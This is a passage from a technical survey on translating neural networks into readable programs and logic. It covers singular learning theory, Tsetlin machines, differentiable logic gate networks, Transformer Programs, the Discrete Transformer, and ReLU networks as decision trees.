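Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, applied this theory to programs. They used Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a finite table of instructions. Each entry determines which symbol to write, which state to enter or which way to move. Murfet and Troiani replaced each entry with a set of probabilities, so the machine sometimes departs from its original instructions. Ordinary machines then become corner points of a smooth space. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) had already set out this approach.

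They then worked out how a machine's structure shapes the loss around its corner point. For an input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i can make the answer wrong. The curvature of the loss with respect to entries i and j depends on the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. This curvature links the directions of two entries if errors in them make the same answers wrong. The loss is flat, at least to second order, in the direction of any entry whose errors never make an answer wrong.

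The worked example is a machine that accepts any string of As and Bs containing an A, run for two steps on the six possible strings of one or two letters. The machine can be varied in 30 directions. Single errors in 24 of them never change an answer, and two further combinations of changes cancel out. The loss curves upwards in only four directions. One of these corresponds to the instruction that keeps the machine in its accepting state when it reads an A, where one would expect an error to do damage.

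This construction maps a known program to a point in a smooth space, but translating a network requires finding the program from the point. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that the geometry around a trained network also reflects its internal structure.

An experiment with small transformers gives the hypothesis some support. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained them to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts are equal. Its answers on the omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because the nesting rule rejects them all and the counting rule accepts them all.

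Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the learning coefficient of each solution. They then added examples chosen to make models less likely to learn one of the solutions and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra sequences that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| With extra sequences whose counts are almost equal | 0.497 |

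The almost nested sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Wang and Murfet expected them to raise the coefficient of the nesting solution, and measurements confirmed that they did, with little effect on the counting solution. All 100 models then learned to count. Both rules classify every added example the same way, so the examples did not reveal which rule was wanted.

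The other intervention also moved the models in the desired direction, but not for the expected reason. The extra sequences should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution. Instead they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for the theory, which describes very small changes. The experiment shows that the coefficient can help to steer which algorithm a small transformer learns, but the theory does not yet reliably predict how the steering will work.

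In the original data, most models learned to count, some learned to check the nesting, and accuracies clustered towards the two extremes. Few models ended up near the vague boundary between the two programs, so the vagueness matters little, at least for this task.

Another gap is that the theory's results describe a Bayesian learner, whereas ordinary network training follows a single path of small steps. Wang and Murfet state that the link between the two is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, estimated coefficients in transformers change at about the times when recognisable structures form, but researchers have mostly matched the two after training ended. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict such a change in advance. The bracket experiment tested a different kind of prediction, about which solution would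 prevail.

The coefficient is also hard to calculate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for simple, shallow quadratic networks. For other networks, researchers usually estimate it by adding random noise to gradient descent and measuring how far the loss rises near the trained parameters. Even an exact value would be a single number, so researchers could use it to tell which of two solutions is simpler, but not to find the rules of either.

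### Learning by mutation and by reward

Wolfram shows in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that a system made entirely of discrete parts can learn, so learning does not strictly require smooth parameters. He built grids of cells in which each cell is on or off and follows one of two fixed rules for combining its neighbours' values. The choice of rule at each position acts as a weight. To train a grid, he switched the rule at one randomly chosen position and kept the change if the total error on the training examples did not increase.

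After 50,000 such mutations, a grid came close to reproducing a function of one variable that jumps between a few values. Other random sequences of mutations led to different grids, which almost always came close too. By comparison, the ordinary network that Wolfram trained on the same function had about 100 adjustable numbers.

This shows that learning does not require derivatives, but the procedure does need many mutations that leave the error unchanged or reduce it slightly. If every mutation scrambled the output completely, keeping those that didn't raise the error would be little better than guessing. Although the parameters change in jumps, the error can still fall in many small steps.

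Wolfram's grids also show that a system made of discrete parts can be hard to interpret. He could see the state of every cell and still found no identifiable mechanism in most of the solutions. In one task, a grid had to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A person can solve it by placing a single cell of the second type in the right position, but mutation usually produced a much more complicated solution. Wolfram concludes that training generally selects complex behaviour that happens to solve the task. His examples support this for his own grids, but they do not rule out simpler mechanisms in networks trained on other tasks.

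A Tsetlin machine is a discrete learner that produces readable rules by design. It consists of many clauses, each joining several conditions with AND (*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, 2026). A clause for sorting letters might be "contains *refund* and does not contain *thanks*". Every clause that is true votes for or against a class, and the class with the highest net vote wins.

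Small counters called Tsetlin automata determine which conditions belong in each clause. A counter might have 200 states, where states 1 to 100 leave a condition out and states 101 to 200 put it in. Feedback on each training example moves the counter up or down by one. A counter at 95 needs a net six upward moves to add its condition, so evidence for the change builds up before the clause changes. The machine therefore learns through small steps in its counters, even though its clauses are discrete.

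Tsetlin machines have reached a much larger scale than Wolfram's grids. *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023) reports that they do well on standard sets of small greyscale images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing, but struggle with more complex colour photographs. A common test with colour photographs is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Granmo combined several specialised machines and let the most confident ones decide, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by twelve percentage points. By July 2025, the best combined machine had reached 82.8%, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025), while a single machine typically reached 60% to 70%. Neural networks have exceeded 99% on the same test.

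These machines do not guarantee short explanations either. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* describes a single machine with 2,000 clauses per class, or 20,000 in all, each limited to 64 conditions. After about eight hours of training, it classified 65% of the test images correctly. Few people could follow how 20,000 clauses vote together, even though anyone can read a single clause.

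The most common way to train networks with two-valued weights still relies on smoothness. The algorithm stores a decimal number for each weight and uses only its sign when running the network. An approximate gradient adjusts the decimal number, and the weight flips when that number crosses zero. Some other methods flip the weights directly, without a decimal copy, but they often use gradients to decide which ones to flip. Training with differentiable logic gates takes a related approach, using a weighted mix of possible gates during training and replacing each mix with a single gate afterwards.

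### Solvers that beat gradient descent

Constraint solvers treat the examples as logical conditions that a program must satisfy. They rule out whole groups of programs that cannot satisfy these conditions, rather than learning gradually. For example, a solver might show that no circuit with a certain first gate fits the examples, and then skip all circuits that begin with that gate.

In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) compared solvers with gradient descent on twelve small programming tasks, using the same examples and task descriptions. For gradient descent, they replaced every unknown choice in a program with a set of probabilities, so that there were slopes to follow. They tried many settings and random starting points, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A solver called Sketch solved all twelve tasks, two other solvers solved eight each, and gradient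 descent solved six.

| Task | Possible programs | Successful gradient descent runs at the best settings | Time taken by Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert a string of bits | about 10⁴ | 100% | 3 seconds |
| Add three single bits | about 10¹³ | none | 4 seconds |
| Add two 2-bit numbers | about 10²² | none | 6 minutes |
| Find an item in a linked list | about 10³³ | none | 92 minutes |
| Merge two sorted lists | about 10¹⁰³ | none | no solution in 40 hours |

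No method solved the additional merging task. Gaunt and colleagues later ran gradient descent for five times as many training steps on the circuit for adding three bits, and three of 2,400 runs succeeded.

They also found why gradient descent fails on such tasks, using a puzzle that people can solve at a glance. Bits form a ring, the first bit is 0 and each bit must equal its neighbours, so every bit must be 0. Gradient descent starts with a random probability for each bit and can get stuck with a block of 1s among the 0s. At the edge of the block, a bit with a probability of one half sits between a 0 and a 1. Its neighbours' influences cancel, so the slope is zero even though the answer is wrong.

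Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of these traps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Basic gradient descent solved the puzzle from every starting point with 4 bits, 53% of them with 8, 14% with 16 and none with 32. Smoothness provides slopes to follow, but they may lead to a trap instead of a solution.

Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more parts than it needed. When the task was to build one simple gate out of others, it succeeded from 36% of starting points with two gates and two wires, and from 60% with three of each. The extra parts appear to give the search more ways to avoid getting stuck. For solvers, a larger space of programs usually makes the search slower.

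This may partly explain why very large networks are easy to train. It also makes the result harder to read, because a model with spare parts is longer than it needs to be. Some gates in the circuits that Gaunt and colleagues found could be deleted without affecting the output. Removing redundancy from a large network is harder if many units each do part of the same computation.

These results are from 2016 and concern tiny programs with exact answers. Most tasks had five examples, and none had more than 16. A solver that must satisfy every condition is poorly suited to a million photographs, some of them mislabelled, because there may be no short program that fits them all. The results also concern gradient descent applied directly to the unknown parts of a program. A language model that writes code combines the two kinds of search differently. Gradient descent trains the model on a large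 amount of text, and the trained model then proposes whole programs that people can test.

### Finding a model and rewriting it

Learning depends on having some way to make progress without trying every candidate. Smooth parameters provide one by giving slopes to follow, but a solver's logical deductions or a Tsetlin machine's counters can also do this. Following slopes has been the most effective method for tasks with many parameters and imperfect data. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that networks owe their power as learners to differentiability, although it does not rule out a discrete method catching up.

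A finished model can still be rewritten as rules, because its weights stay fixed after training and nobody needs to know which way to move them. The single unit from the start of this section needed a slope to get from 0.9 to 1.031, but once trained, its behaviour on inputs of 0 and 1 fits a short rule, "output 1 if the input is 1". Hosang and colleagues converted a decision forest into an equivalent network, which also shows that a model can run in a different form from the one in which it was learned.

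Smooth training may make a network harder to translate into logic. It can leave the network with redundant parts, intermediate values that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and many small influences where a programmer would have used one test. How much harder the translation becomes depends on the network and can't be inferred just from the fact that training needs slopes.

A translator only needs to propose a program and measure its fidelity to the network, not find the exact boundary between two programs. The fidelity may be imperfect if the network lies somewhere between two programs.

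## Training with soft logic and hardening it afterwards

Some researchers design networks that become logic through training, so that they don't have to translate a finished network. During training, the network uses a smooth mixture of options in place of each discrete choice, which gives gradient descent the slopes that discrete units lack. The researchers then harden the model by replacing each mixture with its most probable option. The result is a logic circuit or a program by construction, but it may be less accurate than the smooth model and too long to read.

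### A neuron that selects a gate

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Each neuron applies one logic gate to only two inputs. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. These include AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true), as well as gates that pass on one input or always output the same value.

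Training needs a version of each gate that accepts values between 0 and 1. Petersen and colleagues treat the inputs a and b as the probabilities that two independent statements are true, and calculate the probability that the gate outputs 1. Five of the sixteen formulas are:

| Gate | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Smooth formula | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ab | 0.18 |
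| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | a + b − ab | 0.92 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 |
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | a | 0.90 |
| A implies B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 |

When both inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas match the ordinary gates exactly. Between those values they can give wrong probabilities, because they assume the inputs are independent, and signals inside a network often are not. For example, if A has probability 0.5, the formula for AND gives "A and not A" a value of 0.25, although "A and not A" can never be true.

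The choice of gate has to be smooth as well. Each neuron has 16 adjustable scores, z₁ to z₁₆, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The neuron outputs the weighted average of all 16 gate values. Suppose AND has a weight of 0.5, OR 0.3 and XOR 0.2, and the other weights are negligible. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the output is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.514.

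Gradient descent can now adjust the scores. The slope of the output with respect to a gate's score is the gate's weight times the difference between the gate's value and the average. The slope is −0.167 for AND, 0.122 for OR and 0.045 for XOR. If the correct output is 1, training therefore lowers the score of AND and raises the other two. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, OR's score overtakes AND's on the fourth step.

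Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight. If training stops before OR overtakes AND, the neuron becomes an AND gate. The neurons that feed it harden too, so each of its inputs becomes exactly 0 or 1. If the inputs become 1 and 0, the AND gate outputs 0, whereas the soft neuron output 0.514. An OR or XOR gate would have output 1.

### From gates to a classifier

In a full network of this kind, the wiring between neurons is random and never changes, so training only selects the gates. The network receives an image as bits that record whether each pixel's brightness exceeds each of several thresholds. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. The last layer contains many gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most 1s.

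Petersen and colleagues aimed for speed rather than readability, since computer chips can run logic gates very efficiently. A circuit of 48,000 gates classified over a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. A larger circuit of 384,000 gates classified 98.47% of the digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which were harder, accuracy rose from 51.3% with 48,000 gates to 62.1% with 5.12 million. The best ordinary network in the comparison that had no special structure for images reached 74.3%, but it used finer colour information.

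### The discretization gap

The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the soft network and its hardened version. Petersen and colleagues found a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points on handwritten digits, because most neurons had converged to a single gate by the end of training.

On harder images the gap is larger. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks with six layers of 64,000 gates. Hardening lowered their accuracy from 52.0% to 50.7% on CIFAR-10 test images, and from 83.4% to 80.4% on the training images of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In further tests on CIFAR-10, deeper networks had larger gaps, which also took longer to shrink during training. In a trained 12-layer network, almost half the neurons had gate weights that were still about as spread out as in an untrained network. Most of these undecided neurons were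 in the early layers.

Their remedy is to run one gate per neuron at each training step. They add random noise to the neuron's 16 scores and use the gate with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each gate's chance of being selected exactly equals its softmax weight. The neuron in the example would act as AND in half of the steps, as OR in 30% and as XOR in 20%.

Selecting a single gate brings back the problem of missing slopes. A straight-through estimator avoids this by using the selected gate in the forward calculation, which produces the network's answer, and the soft mixture in the backward calculation, which produces the slopes. These are not the true slopes of the function the network computes, but they are often good enough to train it.

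This combination reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 by 98% and left no neurons undecided. It also matched the original method's best hardened accuracy about 4.5 times faster. The hardened 12-layer network classified about 57% of test images correctly.

### Does the noise or the single gate close the gap?

Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter loss. Hardening moves each neuron from a mixture of gates to a single one, which changes its weights abruptly. This can raise the loss a lot if the loss curves steeply around the trained scores, but raises it little if the loss is nearly flat there.

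They support this with a calculation. Let τ be the temperature, a number that divides the noisy scores before the softmax, so that a low temperature concentrates the weight on one gate. Training with Gumbel noise then approximately minimises

loss + (π² / 12τ²) × (sum of the curvatures of the loss)

The second term penalises steep curvature, most strongly at low temperatures. Measurements on trained networks were consistent with this, since the estimated sum of curvatures fell as the temperature fell. But the formula leaves out terms proportional to 1/τ³, which are small only when τ is large, so it is least reliable at the low temperatures where it predicts the strongest effect.

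Yousefi and colleagues also trained networks with noise but without selecting a single gate. Noise alone reduced the gap, and adding single-gate selection reduced it further but made training slightly slower. Fully separating the two causes also requires training with single-gate selection and no noise.

Kim (2026) tested all four combinations in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*. The table gives the results at a temperature of 2 for six-layer networks that classified black-and-white digits.

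| Forward calculation in training | Noise | Largest gap during training (points) | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | No | 24 | 0.6 |
| Mixture of gates | Yes | 40 | 2.1 |
| Single gate | No | 0 | 0 |
| Single gate | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Noise made the gap larger when neurons used mixtures, so noise alone does not generally close it. Kim's explanation is that a mixture can blend its gates' outputs into an intermediate value. The soft neuron in the example can output 0.514 even though none of its three gates has a value near that, and later layers may come to depend on the blended value. When training runs only one gate at a time, the network has to work with that gate's output alone.

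The zeros in the table are true by definition, because without noise a network that uses single gates in training is already the hardened circuit, whatever its accuracy. The final gaps were small for every method, and each of the four reached about 58% on CIFAR-10 at its best temperature. In networks of this depth, the choice of method affected how easily training went wrong more than it affected the best result. With noise and single gates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 18.9% at an unsuitable temperature. According to Kim, a low temperature makes the slopes reinforce whichever gate the noise selects, even a poor one. Lowering the temperature only as the neurons came closer to settling on single gates prevented this collapse.

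Given Kim's results, selection of a single gate explains the small gap better than flatness does. But Kim's networks had at most six layers, so flatness may still matter in the 12-layer networks of Yousefi and colleagues, where noise alone did help.

### Why more layers have helped so little

Some logical functions need far fewer gates in a deep circuit than in a shallow one. Deeper logic gate networks should therefore be able to learn more, but for years they were often no more accurate than shallow ones.

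One obstacle to training is that gradients almost vanish as they pass back through the layers. According to *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), each gate in a newly initialised network reduces the gradient to between 10% and 20% of its size. At 15% per layer, about six billionths of it would remain after ten layers. The paper's remedy is to start every neuron with about 90% of its weight on the gate that passes on its first input, so that signals and gradients travel through the network almost unchanged.

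*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the use of 16 scores, one for each gate. Every gate has an exact opposite among the 16, such as AND and NOT-AND. When an input rises, the values of a gate and its opposite move by the same amount in opposite directions. With random starting weights, these movements nearly cancel, so the neuron barely responds to its inputs.

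Choosing the gate with the highest of the 16 scores can also give a hardened neuron that doesn't use the gate closest to its soft behaviour. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a neuron with a weight of 0.4 on gate A, 0.3 on gate B and 0.3 on OR. For inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. Hardening selects A because A has the largest weight, and the output for 01 changes from 0.6 to 0.

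They replace the 16 scores with four numbers, one for the output at each combination of inputs. Hardening rounds each number to 0 or 1, which always gives the closest gate. The neuron with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on AND, OR and XOR becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. It is exactly as close to OR as to AND, which is not obvious from its original weights.

With the new form and the pass-through start, a network 20 times deeper than the original design exceeded the old form's best accuracy in about one eighth as many training steps. Greater depth no longer reduced accuracy, but it did not raise it much either. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 levelled off at roughly 28%.

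Random wiring may be part of the reason. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that an early gate in a deep, randomly wired network influences almost every output. The learning signals it receives from these outputs can be too weak to use or can cancel out. In their design, each gate takes one input from the gate at the same position in the previous layer and the other directly from the image, so it influences only one output.

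With 12,000 gates per layer on CIFAR-10, random wiring gave 50.6% accuracy with four layers and 47.9% with 150. The new wiring gave 53.6% and 56.5%, so accuracy rose with depth, but only by about three points for 37 times as many gates. Widening the network used gates more efficiently. A four-layer network with 128,000 gates per layer reached 57.3% with less than a third as many gates as the 150-layer one.

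### Pure logic that nobody can read

The standard network that Yousefi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 12 layers of 256,000 neurons, or about 3.07 million gates. After hardening, each gate is one line of elementary logic. Printed at 50 lines a page, the circuit would fill more than 60,000 pages. Hardening produces, without a search, a logical form that matches the deployed model on every input, but that form can still be unreadable.

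The wiring is also random, so a typical gate combines two unrelated signals and its output may have no obvious meaning. Higher accuracy requires more gates. Rüttgers and colleagues cite a convolutional version, with structure suited to images, that reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with just under 29 million gates. Ordinary networks are still considerably more accurate.

Simplification makes these circuits somewhat easier to read. In a 100-layer circuit that An and colleagues examined, 88.4% of gates after the first layer only passed on the value from the previous layer, and 11.4% combined it with something from the image. Each output has its own chain of gates, so deleting the pass-through gates would leave a formula of roughly a dozen operations per output. A person could read any one of these formulas, but the prediction is a vote among 12,000 of them, much like the vote among a Tsetlin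 machine's clauses.

Smaller problems need smaller circuits. Petersen and colleagues tested their method on two of the MONK's problems, classic benchmarks in which each example has six attributes. They reached 90.9% and 97.7% accuracy with circuits of only 72 gates, small enough for a patient reader to work through.

### Transformer Programs

Logic gate networks of this kind take inputs of a fixed size. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) applies the same strategy of relaxing and hardening to transformers, to learn readable programs for sequences. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Components called attention heads move information between positions, and small feed-forward networks process each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, every component can read from and write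 to the whole list, so different pieces of information become mixed.

Friedman and colleagues divide the list into separate named variables. Each component reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one. They also limit what a component can do. The main type of attention head has a table that lists, for each value at the current position, which value to look for elsewhere. The head then copies information from the nearest match. Another type counts matches. A feed-forward network acts as a lookup table.

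One of their trained programs works like an induction head. Given "a 3 b 1 a", it answers 3, which followed the earlier "a". The first attention head copies each token to the position after it, so the position of the 3 now also stores an "a". At the final "a", the second head attends to the position with the copied "a" and retrieves the 3 from there.

The variables to read and the values to match are discrete choices. Training uses Gumbel noise to learn a probability for each option, and gradually lowers the temperature (annealing) so that the mixtures of options approach definite choices. A fixed procedure then converts the most probable choices into Python code modelled on RASP.

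Friedman and colleagues reported that Transformer Programs performed on par with standard transformers of comparable size. Their tasks included sorting, recognising correctly nested brackets and finding names in text. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, applied a stricter test on nine algorithmic tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. For each task they trained 48 sizes of model from five random starts and selected the best. Six of the nine results were:

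| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking items by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The last column is the fairer measure of whether a program can add, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Changes to the training data later raised the score for addition to 76.30% and for addition with hints to 84.22%.

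Hardening can account for a large part of the loss of accuracy. One soft model got 90.50% of sums completely right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right. Lee and colleagues took this model from an intermediate stage of training, when its choices may not yet have been sharp, so the figure may overstate the loss for a finished model. Even so, high accuracy before hardening does not guarantee that the extracted program will be accurate.

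Readable code helped to explain some of the errors. One program, which counted how often each item occurs in its input, was correct on every sampled test but output 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no way to output 7, because 7 was never an answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were correct on each of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven items drawn from six symbols.

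Lee and colleagues' analysis of frequency ranking was less conclusive, and they did not recover a complete ranking algorithm from the program. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should list 4, 3 and 1 in order of frequency, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The last step of a Transformer Program is a weighted sum rather than a logical rule. Before the program included the count of 4s in this sum, 3 narrowly led 4 for second place, by 15.894 to 15.797. The count was correct, but its learned weights lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445. A reader can locate the error in the code, but nothing there explains why these weights would be sensible.

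### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, designed to produce shorter programs that can also work with continuous quantities. Each variable is a single number. Attention heads only copy a number from one position to another, and small two-input networks do the arithmetic. The final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

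Annealing again makes the choices definite. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, each component shifts from using a blend of variables to using particular ones. The task error usually falls first, and the gap between the soft and hard versions closes slightly later. Slower annealing can help when a model has more components than necessary. For one such model, extending annealing from 25 to 100 passes through the training data reduced the mean squared error from about 0.004 to less than 0.000001.

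Zhang and colleagues then infer a description of each part from its behaviour. They test whether each attention head almost always reads from a fixed number of steps back, or reads the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Heads that fitted neither pattern turned out not to affect the answer. For each arithmetic network, they use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. Starting from the final output, they substitute these descriptions step by step until only the original inputs remain, then simplify the result with algebra software.

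One task was to tell whether the last two bits differ. The extracted code contains coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but multiplying everything out gives about 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01, where a is the current bit and b the previous one. Apart from small errors, this is a + b − 2ab, the same smooth formula for XOR that logic gate networks use.

Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were 100% accurate on the test set, after rounding, for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, achieved this on 21. The Discrete Transformer clearly failed on division by 3, with 67% accuracy, and on a simulation of magnetic motion, with 2%. It also produced accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. MIPS cannot handle tasks of this kind.

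Success depended on whether the model had the parts the task requires. The table shows how many of three one-layer models, trained from different random starts, gave a valid program.

| Attention heads | Arithmetic networks | Add the last two numbers | Simulate a spring | Compare the last two bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
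| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The pattern follows from the formulas. To add the last two numbers, the model needs one head to fetch the earlier number, and the final weighted sum then adds the two. The spring's next position depends on its two previous positions, so the model needs two heads. Comparing bits involves the product ab, which a weighted sum cannot calculate, so the model needs an arithmetic network.

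Larger models also succeeded, but their programs were longer because several parts learned to do the same thing. Models with four layers, each containing four heads and four arithmetic networks, produced programs of 78, 96 and 85 lines for the three tasks. Adding a small penalty on the final weights during training cut the programs to 22, 34 and 42 lines with little loss of accuracy.

### What the constraints rule out

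The restrictions that make these transformers convertible also limit what they can learn. With two inputs per arithmetic network, a Discrete Transformer could not learn the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). Its typical error was 0.47, barely better than always answering one half. It learned the task when allowed three inputs, but on other tasks extra inputs made it harder for symbolic regression to find a good formula. A calculation that depends on many positions may also need more layers as the sequence grows. Transformer Programs have similar problems. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand in the same restricted form, and some operations took many layers or very large lookup tables.

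The choice of tasks also favours the method. Most of the experiments with the Discrete Transformer used sequences of ten items, and Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules the formula search could not express with its basic operators. The success rate of 20 out of 24 therefore applies to tasks known to have a suitable formula, and gives little indication of how often training on an arbitrary task would produce a short program.

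A program extracted from a constrained model also may not describe an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues showed how much the program depends on the model's design. Their spring model usually calculates each position from the two before it. When they blocked access to those two positions, it learned an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back. In another task, a model that had to output the larger of two numbers normally used arithmetic. Without arithmetic networks, it learned to find the larger number with an attention head and copy it.

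## Exact translation into logic and the size of the result

The Discrete Transformer loses some abilities to gain a logical form, but many ordinary networks already have an exact logical form. A ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree, and a transformer that answers yes or no is equivalent to a sentence in a fairly simple logic. These translations are usually far too long to read. A shorter equivalent may exist, but probably no fast method can find it for every network.

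### A ReLU network as a decision tree

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive, and otherwise off, with an output of 0. Once we know which units are on for a given input, we can delete the others. The remaining units only add and multiply by constants, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Every input with the same on-off pattern gets the same formula, so the network divides its input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

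A decision tree can find the right region by testing one unit at a time. One example is a network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ and adds the outputs of two hidden units. The first unit's sum is x₁ − x₂, and the second's is x₂ − x₁.

| First unit | Second unit | Condition on the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| Off | On | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ |
| Off | Off | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
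| On | On | impossible | none |

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is XOR. We can drop the tree's last branch because its two conditions contradict each other. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) uses an XOR network to illustrate its conversion algorithm, EC-DT.

The questions remain linear in deeper layers. Once a branch fixes which first-layer units are on, each second-layer sum is a weighted sum of those units' outputs, and therefore of the original inputs. EC-DT finds the new weights by setting the outgoing weights of the off units to zero and multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers.

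*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one without loops, has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. It describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. If no branch drops out, each added neuron doubles the number of leaves, the end points of the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. Thirty neurons can thus represent a tree with more than a billion leaves.

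Nguyen and colleagues applied EC-DT to networks with two hidden layers of five units each, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. After they removed contradictory rules and pruned the trees, the average number of rules on standard datasets ranged from about 10 for thyroid disease to 110 for HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions. Networks that steered a simulated sheepdog needed up to 282 rules.

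These numbers are manageable, but the individual rules are hard to read because each had about nine to eleven conditions, and each condition tested a weighted sum of the inputs. For HIGGS, an ordinary decision tree fitted to the network's answers had 86 rules with about seven conditions each, and every condition tested a single input. The tree's fidelity was only 85%.

### Counting the regions

A layer of 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable on-off patterns, but at most 5,051 of them can occur if the layer has only two inputs. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, each with a single pattern.

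We can count the pieces by drawing the lines one at a time. The first line divides the plane into two pieces. The second crosses the first at most once, so it has at most two segments, each of which splits an existing piece in two. The kth line adds at most k pieces, so 100 lines create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 pieces.

For n units in one layer and d inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

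where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 100 units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 100 + 4,950. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) takes the formula from a 1975 result by the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky.

| Number of inputs | Maximum number of regions for 100 units in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | about 79 million |
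| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |

The low count in two dimensions therefore gives little reason to expect a low count for images. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, and with that many inputs the formula excludes none of the patterns.

Additional layers multiply the regions. Inside one region the first layer is linear, so each second-layer unit again switches along a straight line there. With two inputs, a second layer of 100 units can cut each of the 5,051 regions into at most 5,051 pieces, for a maximum of about 25.5 million. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) repeats this argument layer by layer to derive upper limits for deep networks.

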